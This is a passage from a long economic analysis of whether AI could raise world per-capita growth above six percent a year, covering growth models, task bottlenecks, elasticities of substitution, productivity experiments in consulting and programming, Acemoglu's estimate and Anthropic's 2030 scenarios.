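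Tadepalli estimates from recent trends that returns are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. The slower of the two limits overall progress, so efficiency is the likelier constraint, and 1.07 is barely enough for AI progress to sustain itself. The 95 percent range for the efficiency estimate is 0.45 to 2.52. AI progress became self-sustaining in 49 percent of the simulations. It never did so in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but it did in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better measurements of efficiency would therefore resolve more of the uncertainty than better measurements of anything else on the list.

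These studies are about progress in AI itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also models the rest of the economy. In its model, progress in one field helps research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. The whole system can therefore accelerate even when returns in each field are below one. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research but only 5 percent automation of the work in other sectors, growth became infinite within six years, so the model stops being realistic some time before then.

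Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, build and test each improvement before starting on the next. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator, would let more of them work in parallel. Trammell still thinks automated research will probably lead to a technological explosion. But if those tools improve too slowly, automation could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising. That single increase might still be enough for six percent.

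*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) examines how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. If each generation takes three months and is twice as good as the last, AI becomes sixteen times better each year. That growth is extremely fast, but it never becomes infinite. Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero, which is difficult because training runs and experiments take time. Ord also observes that many models describe AI getting cheaper to run rather than more intelligent, so they may understate what AI that improves itself could do.

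Even a feedback loop in AI research that improved the machines very quickly would not automatically raise GDP. Chan and colleagues accept that superhuman systems might speed up progress in other technologies only modestly, because scientists would still have to run experiments, build supply chains for special materials and comply with regulation. For per-capita GDP growth to exceed six percent a year, the machines would also have to do a large part of the world's ordinary work.

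### The returns-to-scale objection

The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the explosive growth in Davidson's work and in Erdil and Besiroglu's follows trivially from their assumptions about returns to scale. In the simplest such model, output is proportional to a power of capital, which includes machine workers. If the exponent is exactly one, growth continues at a constant rate forever. If it is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output becomes infinite at a finite date. Economists call this sensitivity a knife-edge and rightly distrust forecasts that depend on one.

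The foundation adds two arguments that returns would be lower in practice. It expects the 0.32 estimate for research to fall towards zero as the number of researchers grows, unless there is a major breakthrough. It also argues that increasing returns in one business need not mean increasing returns in the whole economy. A pizzeria may learn to make pizza ever more cheaply, but people get tired of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza are of little use for making hamburgers.

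Erdil and Besiroglu answer that growth accelerates across a range of exponents, not just at one exact value. If returns to research are 0.32, any exponent above 0.68 is enough. That is a good answer if the 0.32 figure holds up. If returns to research are only 0.1, the exponent has to exceed 0.9, which leaves much less room for error.

Davidson replies that steady exponential growth is also a knife-edge in most models that try to explain where growth comes from, since a small change in one number makes growth either explode or die away. The economist Jakub Growiec proved this for a wide class of models. Davidson did find a model by Pietro Peretto that avoids the problem. Much as in the pizzeria example, new firms keep appearing and spread research more thinly, which keeps growth steady. But the model implies that the number of firms grows faster than the population, while many real markets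 have become more concentrated. Like Roodman's complaint about standard models, Davidson's reply weakens the case for steady growth but does not show that AI would make growth explode.

The problem is clear in one version of Hanson's 2001 model, where technology improves with experience instead of at a fixed rate. Lowering the weight of human labour from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the time in which output doubles from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 steady growth becomes impossible. Nobody can measure the weight of labour that precisely, and Hanson based his main results on the version with a fixed rate. In that version, doubling every input except technology raises output by only about 70 percent, yet growth still reaches 45 percent because computer prices fall. That result does not depend on finely tuned returns to scale.

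The objection is weaker still against the six percent claim, because the claim covers only ten years and a knife-edge concerns the very long run. Suppose an economy reinvests a fixed share of its output, and doubling all its inputs raises output by 74 percent instead of 100. If we ignore wear and tear and new ideas, growth that starts at 30 percent a year takes about 45 years to fall to 6.9 percent. Diminishing returns of this size would rule out an endless boom, but growth that starts at 7.3 percent would still meet the claim, because its ten-year average would be less than a percentage point below its starting rate.

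The foundation's forecast is closer to this than its criticism suggests. The foundation expects AI to bring a temporary speedup that "could be quite dramatic", and mainly doubts that growth could stay at 30 percent a year. It gives no reason why such a speedup could not raise growth to six percent a year for a decade.

### What six percent needs and what only explosive growth needs

The table shows the result of each calculation for both growth rates. The first row is based on the assumption that capital grows as fast as output, and the second uses Hanson's price declines with today's population growth.

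| Condition | Six percent claim | Explosive growth (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective labour | 5.4% a year | About 28% a year |
| Part of labour's weight that passes to machines, in Hanson's 2001 model | About an eighth | About seven tenths |
| Highest cost of a machine worker, with 20% saving | About $25,000 | About $8,500 |
| How often research effort doubles, if research does everything | Every four and a half years | Every year |
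| Real return on investment, in Hanson's 1998 model | About 9% | About 32% |
| Returns to research effort above one | Not needed | Needed only if automated research has to drive the acceleration by itself |

Neither six percent nor 30 percent growth strictly requires AI that improves itself. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, a fast-growing workforce produces 30 percent growth with no new ideas, and six percent requires far less. Evidence about whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration therefore has limited bearing on the six percent claim. Returns to AI research below one would rule out one route to very fast growth, but machines could still work in production and the number of machine researchers could still grow.

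Six percent growth requires machines to take over a substantial amount of work across the world economy, not only in software, within ten years. Both columns also assume that the work machines cannot do will not limit growth in the rest of the economy. People would still do most of the work at six percent growth, so the conditions in that column depend more than those in the other column on how well cheap machine work can substitute for scarce human work.

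## Growth models in which some tasks stay scarce

Hanson's growth model, like those that Erdil and Besiroglu review, produces fast growth because cheap machine work can largely make up for scarce human work. Many growth economists think machine work mostly cannot do this. In their models, bottleneck tasks limit total output, so automating part of the economy raises output only up to a ceiling. The lower the ceiling, the more these models count against the six percent claim, but in most versions it is high enough to allow a decade or more of six percent growth.

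### Cheap light and expensive string quartets

Making something nearly free adds little to total output if people were not spending much on it. In Nordhaus's history of artificial light, the price of light fell so far over two centuries that households spent a smaller share of their income on it, even though they used much more. If a price falls a thousandfold and people use a hundred times as much, they spend a tenth of what they did before.

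Suppose an economy spends 4 percent of its income on light, and the elasticity of substitution between light and everything else is 0.5. Free light could then raise output by at most 8.5 percent, even if everyone who had produced light moved to other work. Spread over two hundred years, that adds 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. The gains also shrink as light gets cheaper. Halving its price saves people about 2 percent of their income when light takes up 4 percent of it, but only half a percent when light takes up 1 percent.

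Computers have followed a similar pattern. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew very quickly over the same period, but its price fell even faster. The figures come from a 2024 release, so they exclude most of the boom in AI spending.

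The economist William Baumol described how services become relatively more expensive when their productivity grows slowly, an effect now called Baumol's cost disease. A string quartet still takes four players half an hour to perform, as it did in Beethoven's day. Factory workers produce far more per hour than they did then, so their wages have risen, and musicians' wages have had to rise too, or few people would become musicians. Concerts have therefore become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. This effect slows growth because the activities that improve least take up a growing share of spending.

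If an economy at first spends half its income on work whose productivity rises 10 percent a year and half on work whose productivity never rises, again with an elasticity of 0.5, it starts out growing 5 percent a year. After twenty years, the improving work accounts for 28 percent of spending, and growth is 2.8 percent. After fifty years, growth is below 1 percent, although the productivity of the improving work still rises 10 percent a year.

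### The task model

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, output comes from a long list of tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a growing share. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, which makes every task essential. With an elasticity of exactly 0.5, the formula is simple:

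1/*Y* = the average of 1/*y* over all tasks

where *Y* is total output and *y* is the amount of each task that people or machines do. If machines do an unlimited amount of one task, its term falls to zero, but the other terms remain and keep *Y* finite.

Automation spreads machines over more tasks and concentrates people on fewer. In the long run, growth comes from that concentration, because each task that still needs people gets more of them. If machines take over a fraction *x* of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person eventually grows at a rate of

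*x* / (1 − *σ*)

where *σ* is the elasticity. People do an ever smaller share of the tasks, yet growth stays steady. This may explain how a century of automation could coincide with a century of two percent growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 1.7 percent of their remaining human tasks each year since 1950. With their elasticity of 0.3, the formula gives growth of 2.4 percent a year, not far from the historical rate. For growth of six percent, the whole economy would have to automate 4.2 percent of its remaining tasks each year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that makers of computers and electronics, one of the fastest industries to automate, did so at that rate between 1987 and 2017.

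If machines take over every task in both production and research, growth can explode because no human task limits it. Aghion and his co-authors accept that this is possible in principle. But *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) summarises their argument as saying that the sectors that are hardest to improve still limit growth.

### What free software and free office work would add

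Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The idea goes back to Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines and people improve at each task at different rates. Firms automate a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a person. The switch itself saves nothing, but firms gain afterward because the machine keeps improving and the person hardly does. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87 percent of their later growth in total factor productivity, even if machines had improved just as much.

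The weakest part of this work is the measurement of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list a hundred or more essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far businesses had automated each one over the decades. By its estimates, businesses had automated a third of the tasks by 1950 and 81 percent by 2023. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, the estimated advantage of machines falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

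Jones and Tonetti also calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks. Free, unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at an elasticity of 0.5, because software is only about 2 percent of GDP. They assume that cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, accounts for a third of GDP. Making it free would raise GDP by just under a fifth at an elasticity of 0.3, raise it by half at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75.

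Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) cites a similar 19 percent gain from an essay by Charles Jones, which it attributes to replacing half of all inputs. This is probably a mistake, because the formula gives 19 percent for replacing inputs worth a third of GDP, or half of labour's share, and 35 percent for inputs worth half of GDP.

These calculations hold the amount of every other task fixed, as if the people who used to do cognitive work stopped working. If those people instead moved to the remaining human tasks and became as good at them as the people already there, the gain from free cognitive work would rise from 19 percent to 48 percent, with the same elasticity of 0.3 and no extra capital.

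Spread over ten years and added to ordinary growth of two percent a year, a 19 percent gain would bring annual growth to 3.8 percent, and a 48 percent gain would bring it to 6.1 percent. Whether this model supports the six percent claim therefore depends on whether displaced office workers find other useful work. Retraining accountants as electricians takes time, so the gain in the first decade would probably fall between the two figures. New investment in tools and buildings for the extra electricians would raise the gain.

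### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti then add a feedback loop, in which automation speeds up research and research speeds up automation, and simulate growth from 2020. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business, and growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in this version becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

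In the fast version, growth easily exceeds six percent a year, even with a low elasticity and bottlenecks that take forty years to disappear. Growth is faster still in newer runs from Jones's May 2026 slides, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. But the fast version assumes that American income per person grew by 4.2 percent a year in the early 2020s, and actual growth was much lower. Its dates would have to move later by however long AI takes to make other industries improve as quickly as computer-making. Jones and Tonetti regard the two versions as extremes and expect something in between.

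Jones also considers a scenario in which AI is business as usual. Electricity, engines and computers automated much work without lifting American growth above two percent, perhaps because the economy needed all of them just to keep growth from slowing. Erdil and Besiroglu accept this as a sensible presumption about most new technologies, but argue that AI differs because it could let investment produce labour. Their argument is good if AI can do most jobs, but much weaker if it can do only some of them.

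In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that the model treats innovation as equally useful everywhere, when firms would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. The model also leaves out digital workers, whose number could grow with investment. Both are real omissions, but rising wages have given firms good reason to automate nursing and building repairs for decades, and these jobs still need a lot of human work.

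### How high the ceiling is

A simple example shows how much growth is possible before bottlenecks stop it. Suppose that labour is the only scarce input, the elasticity is 0.5, and every task starts with the same number of workers. Now let machines do a share *s* of the tasks for nothing. Those tasks drop out of the average in the formula above, which multiplies output by 1/(1 − *s*). Their workers then move to the remaining tasks, each of which now has 1/(1 − *s*) times as many people. Total output therefore rises by a factor of

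1/(1 − *s*)²

Automating half of all tasks quadruples output. Output doubles because half the tasks no longer limit it, and doubles again because twice as many people work on the remaining tasks. After that, further improvements in the machines do not raise output.

Output would reach this ceiling in just over five years at 30 percent annual growth, and in almost 24 years at six percent. Bottlenecks can therefore rule out lasting explosive growth without ruling out the six percent claim.

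The table repeats the calculation for other elasticities. The last two columns show the share of tasks that machines would have to take over within ten years if automation were the only source of growth.

| Elasticity between tasks | Output if half of tasks become free | Years of 6% growth this allows | Share of tasks for ten years at 6% | Share of tasks for ten years at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
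| 0 | 2 times | 12 | 44% | 93% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 times | 15 | 37% | 88% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 times | 17 | 33% | 84% |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 24 | 25% | 73% |
| 0.7 | 10 times | 40 | 16% | 54% |

Even if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is zero, meaning no task can replace another, automating half of them doubles output because workers can move to the other half. At an elasticity of 0.5, automating about 17 percent of tasks would be enough to raise growth above six percent a year if other improvements kept adding two percent a year.

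Real automation would deliver less than this. Machine work costs something, and if it cut the cost of half the tasks to a tenth instead of to zero, output would rise 2.3-fold instead of fourfold. Workers need time to retrain, and they need vehicles, buildings and land, which the example leaves out. It would also be extraordinarily fast for machines to take over a quarter or a third of the world's work in ten years.

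### Physical work

Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Jones gives self-driving cars as an example of how slow automation can be. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race for driverless cars more than twenty years ago, in 2005.

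Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts instead that robots will match a typical worker at general physical labour around the end of this decade, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent by 2040. The post attributes almost all of its disagreement with Jones to when such robots will arrive. It argues that robots can now learn about as well as people, so most of what remains is ordinary hardware engineering and the cost of training. If that is right, Jones's historical data end too early, between 2017 and 2023, to show the change. But the post's main evidence is progress on computer tasks, and robots also have to be safe, durable and cheap. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a price of about $100,000 for an industrial robot that does a single job such as spot welding.

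Erdil and Besiroglu consider slow automation one of the more convincing objections to explosive growth, though they still think it unlikely to succeed. They expect at most 30 to 40 years between AI's first noticeable effects on the economy and full automation, because hardware and software improve so quickly. Their example of a delay long enough to prevent explosive growth has output rising ten-thousandfold over 80 years, which is still 12 percent a year, twice the six percent threshold.

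In these models, steady automation produces most of its growth near the end, when the last bottlenecks disappear. This strengthens the case for explosive growth at some point this century but weakens the case for it in the 2030s. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, if machines take over 1 percent of the original tasks each year, growth starts at 2 percent, reaches 4 percent after 50 years, and reaches 6 percent only after about 67. For growth to average 6 percent in the first decade, machines would have to take over about 2.5 percent of the original tasks each year.

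### Energy, land and materials

AI cannot create more land or ore, and the machines need power. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the world is far from running out of these resources. By their figures, sunlight brings the Earth about a thousand times as much energy as people use, and built-up areas cover only about 1.5 percent of habitable land. They conclude that output could grow roughly a hundredfold before these limits mattered, even with no gains in efficiency. Fundamental physical limits, such as the minimum energy a computation can use, are even further away.

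This shows that there is enough energy and land, but not that people could put them to use quickly. Ten years of six percent growth per person would nearly double gross world product. If energy and materials had to grow in step, the world would have to build almost as many mines, power stations and grids in a decade as it has now. Better efficiency would reduce that number, but probably not enough to make the task easy.

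Erdil and Besiroglu cite China, whose economy sustained growth of about 10 percent a year. This is strong evidence that a large country can build fast enough for six percent growth. But China was catching up with richer countries, and it could import materials from a world economy growing much more slowly.

Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to estimate the risk of an unforeseen bottleneck. Growth rates have risen about thirtyfold since farming began, and one major bottleneck has appeared, when population stopped growing in step with output. A standard rule for rare events gives a 40 percent chance of another before growth rates rise tenfold. The same rule gives about 24 percent for a threefold rise, which would bring rich countries to six percent. A single past case is a poor basis for any probability, and they put the chance that scarce resources will prevent explosive growth well below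 40 percent.

### Experiments and checking

Research can also stall if AI produces ideas faster than people can test them. As the early stages of research get easier, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck.

A backlog of untested ideas would not by itself show that testing had slowed, because it can grow even while scientists run more experiments, if new ideas arrive faster still. But saving time on the early stages of research brings only a limited gain. If AI saved a scientist seven hours of a forty-hour week, and the scientist spent them on the rest of the job, output would rise by about a fifth. For research alone to bring growth to six percent, research effort would have to rise about fourteenfold in ten years.

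More papers do not necessarily mean proportionally more progress, either. Hao and colleagues (2026), cited by Bazzichi and colleagues, found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, but that the range of topics studied has narrowed by nearly 5 percent. Some of the difference in output may arise because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner.

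Erdil and Besiroglu think difficult research is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because enough cheap machine workers could raise output without new ideas. Their argument depends on the machines doing ordinary work well, which raises the problem of checking that work.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that checking AI's work will become the main limit on growth. The cost of getting a machine to do a task falls with the price of computing, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. On this view, chatbots, images and short pieces of code found customers first because people can judge them in seconds. Using AI to check other AI may give false confidence if both have the same blind spots. Replacing junior staff with AI may also leave fewer people with the experience to check difficult work later.

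The argument is strongest for work such as medical treatment or business strategy, where results take years to appear, and weakest for proofs and programs that a computer can test. It also bears on the six percent claim, because measured GDP could rise faster than the real benefits if customers paid for a lot of plausible but faulty work before discovering the faults.

Erdil and Besiroglu discuss a similar problem, that AI may be too unreliable to work without supervision. If people had to keep a quarter of all tasks and the elasticity was one third, output could rise eightfold. They accept that this might be too little for explosive growth. An eightfold rise would still be enough for about 35 years of growth at six percent.

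### Regulation

Governments can keep a task scarce by requiring a person to do it. Erdil and Besiroglu consider limits on training large AI models, bans on unsupervised AI in courts and hospitals, and copyright rules that restrict training data. They doubt that such rules would hold back growth for several decades. Governments around the world would have to keep enforcing them despite the wealth and military power they were giving up. Enforcement would also get harder as better software reduced the computing power needed to train a model.

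Their historical example is England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting machinery exports. Smugglers took workers, machines and blueprints abroad from the 1780s, and the government had dropped the bans by the 1840s.

The example offers less support for the six percent claim, because even a twenty-year delay would make the claim false. Explosive growth could still come later in the century, but the claim requires a decade of fast growth that begins by 2034. Ordinary rules about licences and liability could cause such a delay even if nobody tried to stop AI. Even if only a few of the largest economies had such rules, slow adoption there would pull down the world average.

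### Services people want from people

People may still want a human to provide some services even when a machine does them better. Computers play chess better than any person, but audiences still watch human tournaments. Many people may also prefer a human teacher or therapist. Demand for human workers can also survive when machines learn one part of a job. Jones notes that in 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do much more than read scans.

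Erdil and Besiroglu guess that people would insist on a human for 5 to 10 percent of today's tasks, and they think an elasticity of about 0.7 is realistic. Under those assumptions, automating everything else would raise output at least a thousandfold. They therefore think a preference for human service is very unlikely to prevent explosive growth.

That estimate is very sensitive to the elasticity. Economists have mostly measured how easily capital as a whole replaces labour, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87 for the United States. Jones and Tonetti argue that such figures overstate how easily one task can replace another, because they include firms' ability to automate more tasks when wages rise. They also cite a review of many studies that found a figure of only 0.3 for capital and labour, and use that as their elasticity between tasks. If people still do a tenth of tasks,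 an elasticity of 0.3 means output can rise at most about 27-fold. Growing at six percent a year, the economy would reach that limit in 56 years.

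## From task experiments to national output

A bottleneck model requires estimates of how much AI speeds up each task and how much of the economy's work it reaches. Researchers can measure the speedups directly, and they find large gains on many tasks. Forecasters who scale those gains up to a whole country mostly predict less than two extra percentage points of growth a year. World per-capita GDP grows at about two percent a year, so reaching six percent would take about four more points. In the few forecasts above four points, AI takes over a large part of all work.

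### Faster tasks

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers on realistic tasks, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a contract. Some worked without AI, and the rest used one of 13 language models, assigned at random. Each task paid $15 for acceptable work and $30 for good work. People with AI earned 81 percent more base pay per minute, mostly because they worked faster, and experts graded their work about a third of a standard deviation higher. With bonuses included, their pay per minute was 146 percent higher, but that figure depends on the experiment's pay scale as well as on the work.

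Newer models helped more, with each additional year of progress cutting task time by about 8 percent. The gains came mainly from analysis and writing, where AI added $1.58 a minute. On tasks that took several steps in other software, such as building a project chart and emailing it, AI added only $0.34, which could easily be due to chance. Participants had a chatbot but no agent that could operate the software for them, so the $0.34 figure is a poor guide to current systems.

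Programming has the most evidence. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three field experiments in which companies gave a random subset of their developers an early tool that completes lines of code. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool finished 26 percent more tasks, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 percent. In other trials, programmers using AI finished isolated tasks 21 to 56 percent faster, but another trial found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19 percent slower.

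### A company that doubled its code changes

Short trials can't show what happens when a whole firm reorganises around AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should double their output within a year. The company measured output in pull requests (proposed changes to its code). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

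The company reached its target in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 by April 2026. To separate the effect of AI from other changes, He and colleagues compared how much each developer's output changed after they started using AI with the change among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, which accounts for a good part of the doubling but not all. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and grew with use.

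Developers chose when to adopt AI, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14 and 18 percent, and neither result is clearly different from zero. However, these methods probably understate an effect that grows over time.

The extra changes were substantive. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the increase. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes. But each reviewer handled twice as many, and the share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically rose from 19 to 84 percent. This fits the prediction by Catalini and colleagues that human checking becomes scarce as machine work becomes cheap.

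The company was also unusually favourable to AI use, so He and colleagues treat their result as an upper bound rather than an industry average. It encouraged developers to experiment and put no limit on spending. Its bill for the main coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer a month, or about $10,000 a year. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the gain was 12 percent, which could be due to chance, so firms that run mainly on old code may gain less.

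### From code to software that people use

A pull request is only a step towards a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer who had been active exactly a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools.

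Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, from code completion to agents that work alone, wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases (finished versions for users). Their pull requests rose about 2.5-fold, so the doubling He and colleagues observed is compatible with a much smaller rise in finished software.

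Most of the gain disappears because people still have to decide what to build, review the changes and make the parts work together before a release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows it, even lower than the figures economists usually assume for the whole economy. In a simple version of their model, where writing code starts as half the cost of a release and the human work stays fixed, unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only 26 percent.

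The 180 percent figure also exaggerates the rise in total coding. It averages each developer's percentage change, so someone who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as someone who goes from 100 to 200. Agents that work alongside a programmer raised commits by 217 percent among the least active quarter of developers, but by 62 percent among the most active quarter. Weighting each quarter by its usual number of commits cuts the average effect of these agents from 109 percent to about 70 percent.

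More releases do not guarantee more use, either. Demirer and colleagues studied four large software marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. Releases of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take time to find them. The study leaves out software that companies write for themselves, where AI might help more.

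Outside programming, the gain shrinks further because AI speeds up only some of the tasks in a job. If AI doubles the speed of a task that takes a fifth of someone's week, it frees only a tenth of the week, and the worker may spend that time on something that adds little to output. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found only small effects of chatbots on earnings and hours in Danish government records, according to *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026). Earnings and hours are imperfect signs of output, but a large gain would probably have affected at least one of them.

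All of this evidence is quickly becoming outdated. The GitHub comparisons end in December 2025 and the company data in April 2026, so neither covers the most recent agents. Better agents could take over reviewing and testing as well as coding, which would remove some of the losses.

### Acemoglu's multiplication

The best-known method for estimating national productivity gains from savings on individual tasks comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. His paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) uses Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up 2 percent of GDP and its cost falls by 10 percent, total factor productivity rises by 0.2 percent. The national gain is the sum of these increases over every task that AI affects. The theorem is accurate only for small changes.

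The forecast for the United States over ten years multiplies four numbers:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.53 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent

The first number is the share of tasks that AI could help with, and the second is the share of those tasks that firms would find profitable to automate within ten years. Together they imply that AI affects 4.6 percent of all tasks. The third is the saving in labour costs, 27 percent, which comes from experiments with writing and customer support. The fourth is labour's share of costs, which is included because AI saves on labour but not on buildings or equipment. The published total implies that this share is about 53 percent.

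The 0.66 percent is the gain for the whole decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. GDP would rise somewhat more, because firms would invest to use the new technology. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts Acemoglu's estimate of the GDP gain at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over ten years.

Acemoglu thinks even this may be too high, because the experiments tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Boiling an egg is easy, since anyone can see whether it worked and the outcome depends on few things. Diagnosing a persistent cough is hard, because the cause depends on the patient's history and nobody may ever learn the right answer. Allowing for smaller savings on hard tasks lowers the forecast by about a quarter. AI's recent successes in mathematics and programming are mostly on problems whose answers a computer can check, so they do not show whether hard tasks will remain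 harder for AI.

The forecast also leaves out new kinds of work and any effect of AI on science. Acemoglu accepts that either could matter eventually but assumes neither will within ten years. That assumption looks much less plausible now than it did in 2024.

### How newer AI changes the factors

The factors multiply, so modest changes to each greatly change the result. Doubling the first three would raise the gain eightfold, to about 5 percent.

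The first factor is usually called exposure. *The Jagged Global Economy* (2026) defines it as the working time that current AI could save, whether or not anyone uses it. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) doubles Acemoglu's exposure figure to about 40 percent of the economy. But it keeps the adoption figure of 23 percent and still forecasts only a 1.5 percent rise in GDP by 2035.

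Adoption therefore deserves as much attention as capability. Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) estimated that AI could make cognitive workers 30 percent more productive and that their work accounts for 60 percent of the economy. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 18 percent over ten years. This calculation uses Acemoglu's method but assumes that nearly everyone who does cognitive work adopts AI. The result is 27 times as large as his, although the gain per task is similar.

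The saving per task is also growing. If task times kept falling by Merali's 8 percent a year for a decade, the same tasks would take 57 percent less time than they do with today's models. Merali uses the experimental results in Acemoglu's framework to forecast a 20 percent rise in US productivity over ten years. Cheaper tasks alone cannot explain so large a rise, because if AI still affected only 4.6 percent of tasks, making them free would add about 2.4 percent by Acemoglu's multiplication. The forecast must therefore also rely on AI reaching far more of the economy, which an experiment on half-hour tasks cannot test.

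### Anthropic's three scenarios

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an economic model that lets readers set these factors themselves. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the model, in which AI takes over or speeds up a growing share of cognitive work in the United States until 2030. The model includes bottlenecks, whose theory the co-author Charles Jones helped develop, and sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.5.

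The table compares Acemoglu's factors with those of the three scenarios. It gives the gain per task as a logarithm because logarithms handle large changes better. A gain of 0.30 means that the cost of a task falls by 26 percent, and a gain of 0.80 means a fall of 55 percent.

| | Acemoglu, over ten years | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
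| Share of those done with AI | 23% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain per task | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share | 53% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Rise in total factor productivity | 0.66% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.1–1.6% | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in 2029 | – | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

The modest scenario is close to Acemoglu's forecast but takes a few years instead of ten. In the extreme scenario, GDP rises far more than productivity, mainly because firms build new capital to do the automated work. By 2030 the capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would have been without AI. If investors supplied capital less readily, GDP would be 21 percent above the path without AI instead of 32 percent.

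The extreme scenario in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* makes very strong assumptions. It assumes that by the start of 2030, AI does 30 percent of all the work that people did before, or about half of all cognitive work. In mid-2026, AI did about 1.4 percent, by the paper's cautious starting figures. The scenario also assumes that AI more than doubles productivity on the tasks it is used for, does 90 percent of them without a worker, and creates no new tasks for people. The paper says this would probably require AI that improves itself, together with fast adoption.

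Many people are worse off in that scenario. Unemployment among cognitive workers reaches 18 percent, and their wages are 11.5 percent lower than they would be without AI. Wages in other jobs are 34 percent higher, because workers such as electricians and nurses become scarce relative to everything else. Labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent, so nearly all the extra income goes to owners of capital.

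Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the 15 percent is not a forecast. They also asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI's abilities and use in 2030, and fed the answers into the model. The median result was 5.3 percent growth, close to the substantial scenario. Few respondents can know how quickly firms will adopt AI, so the result is better evidence about public opinion than about growth.

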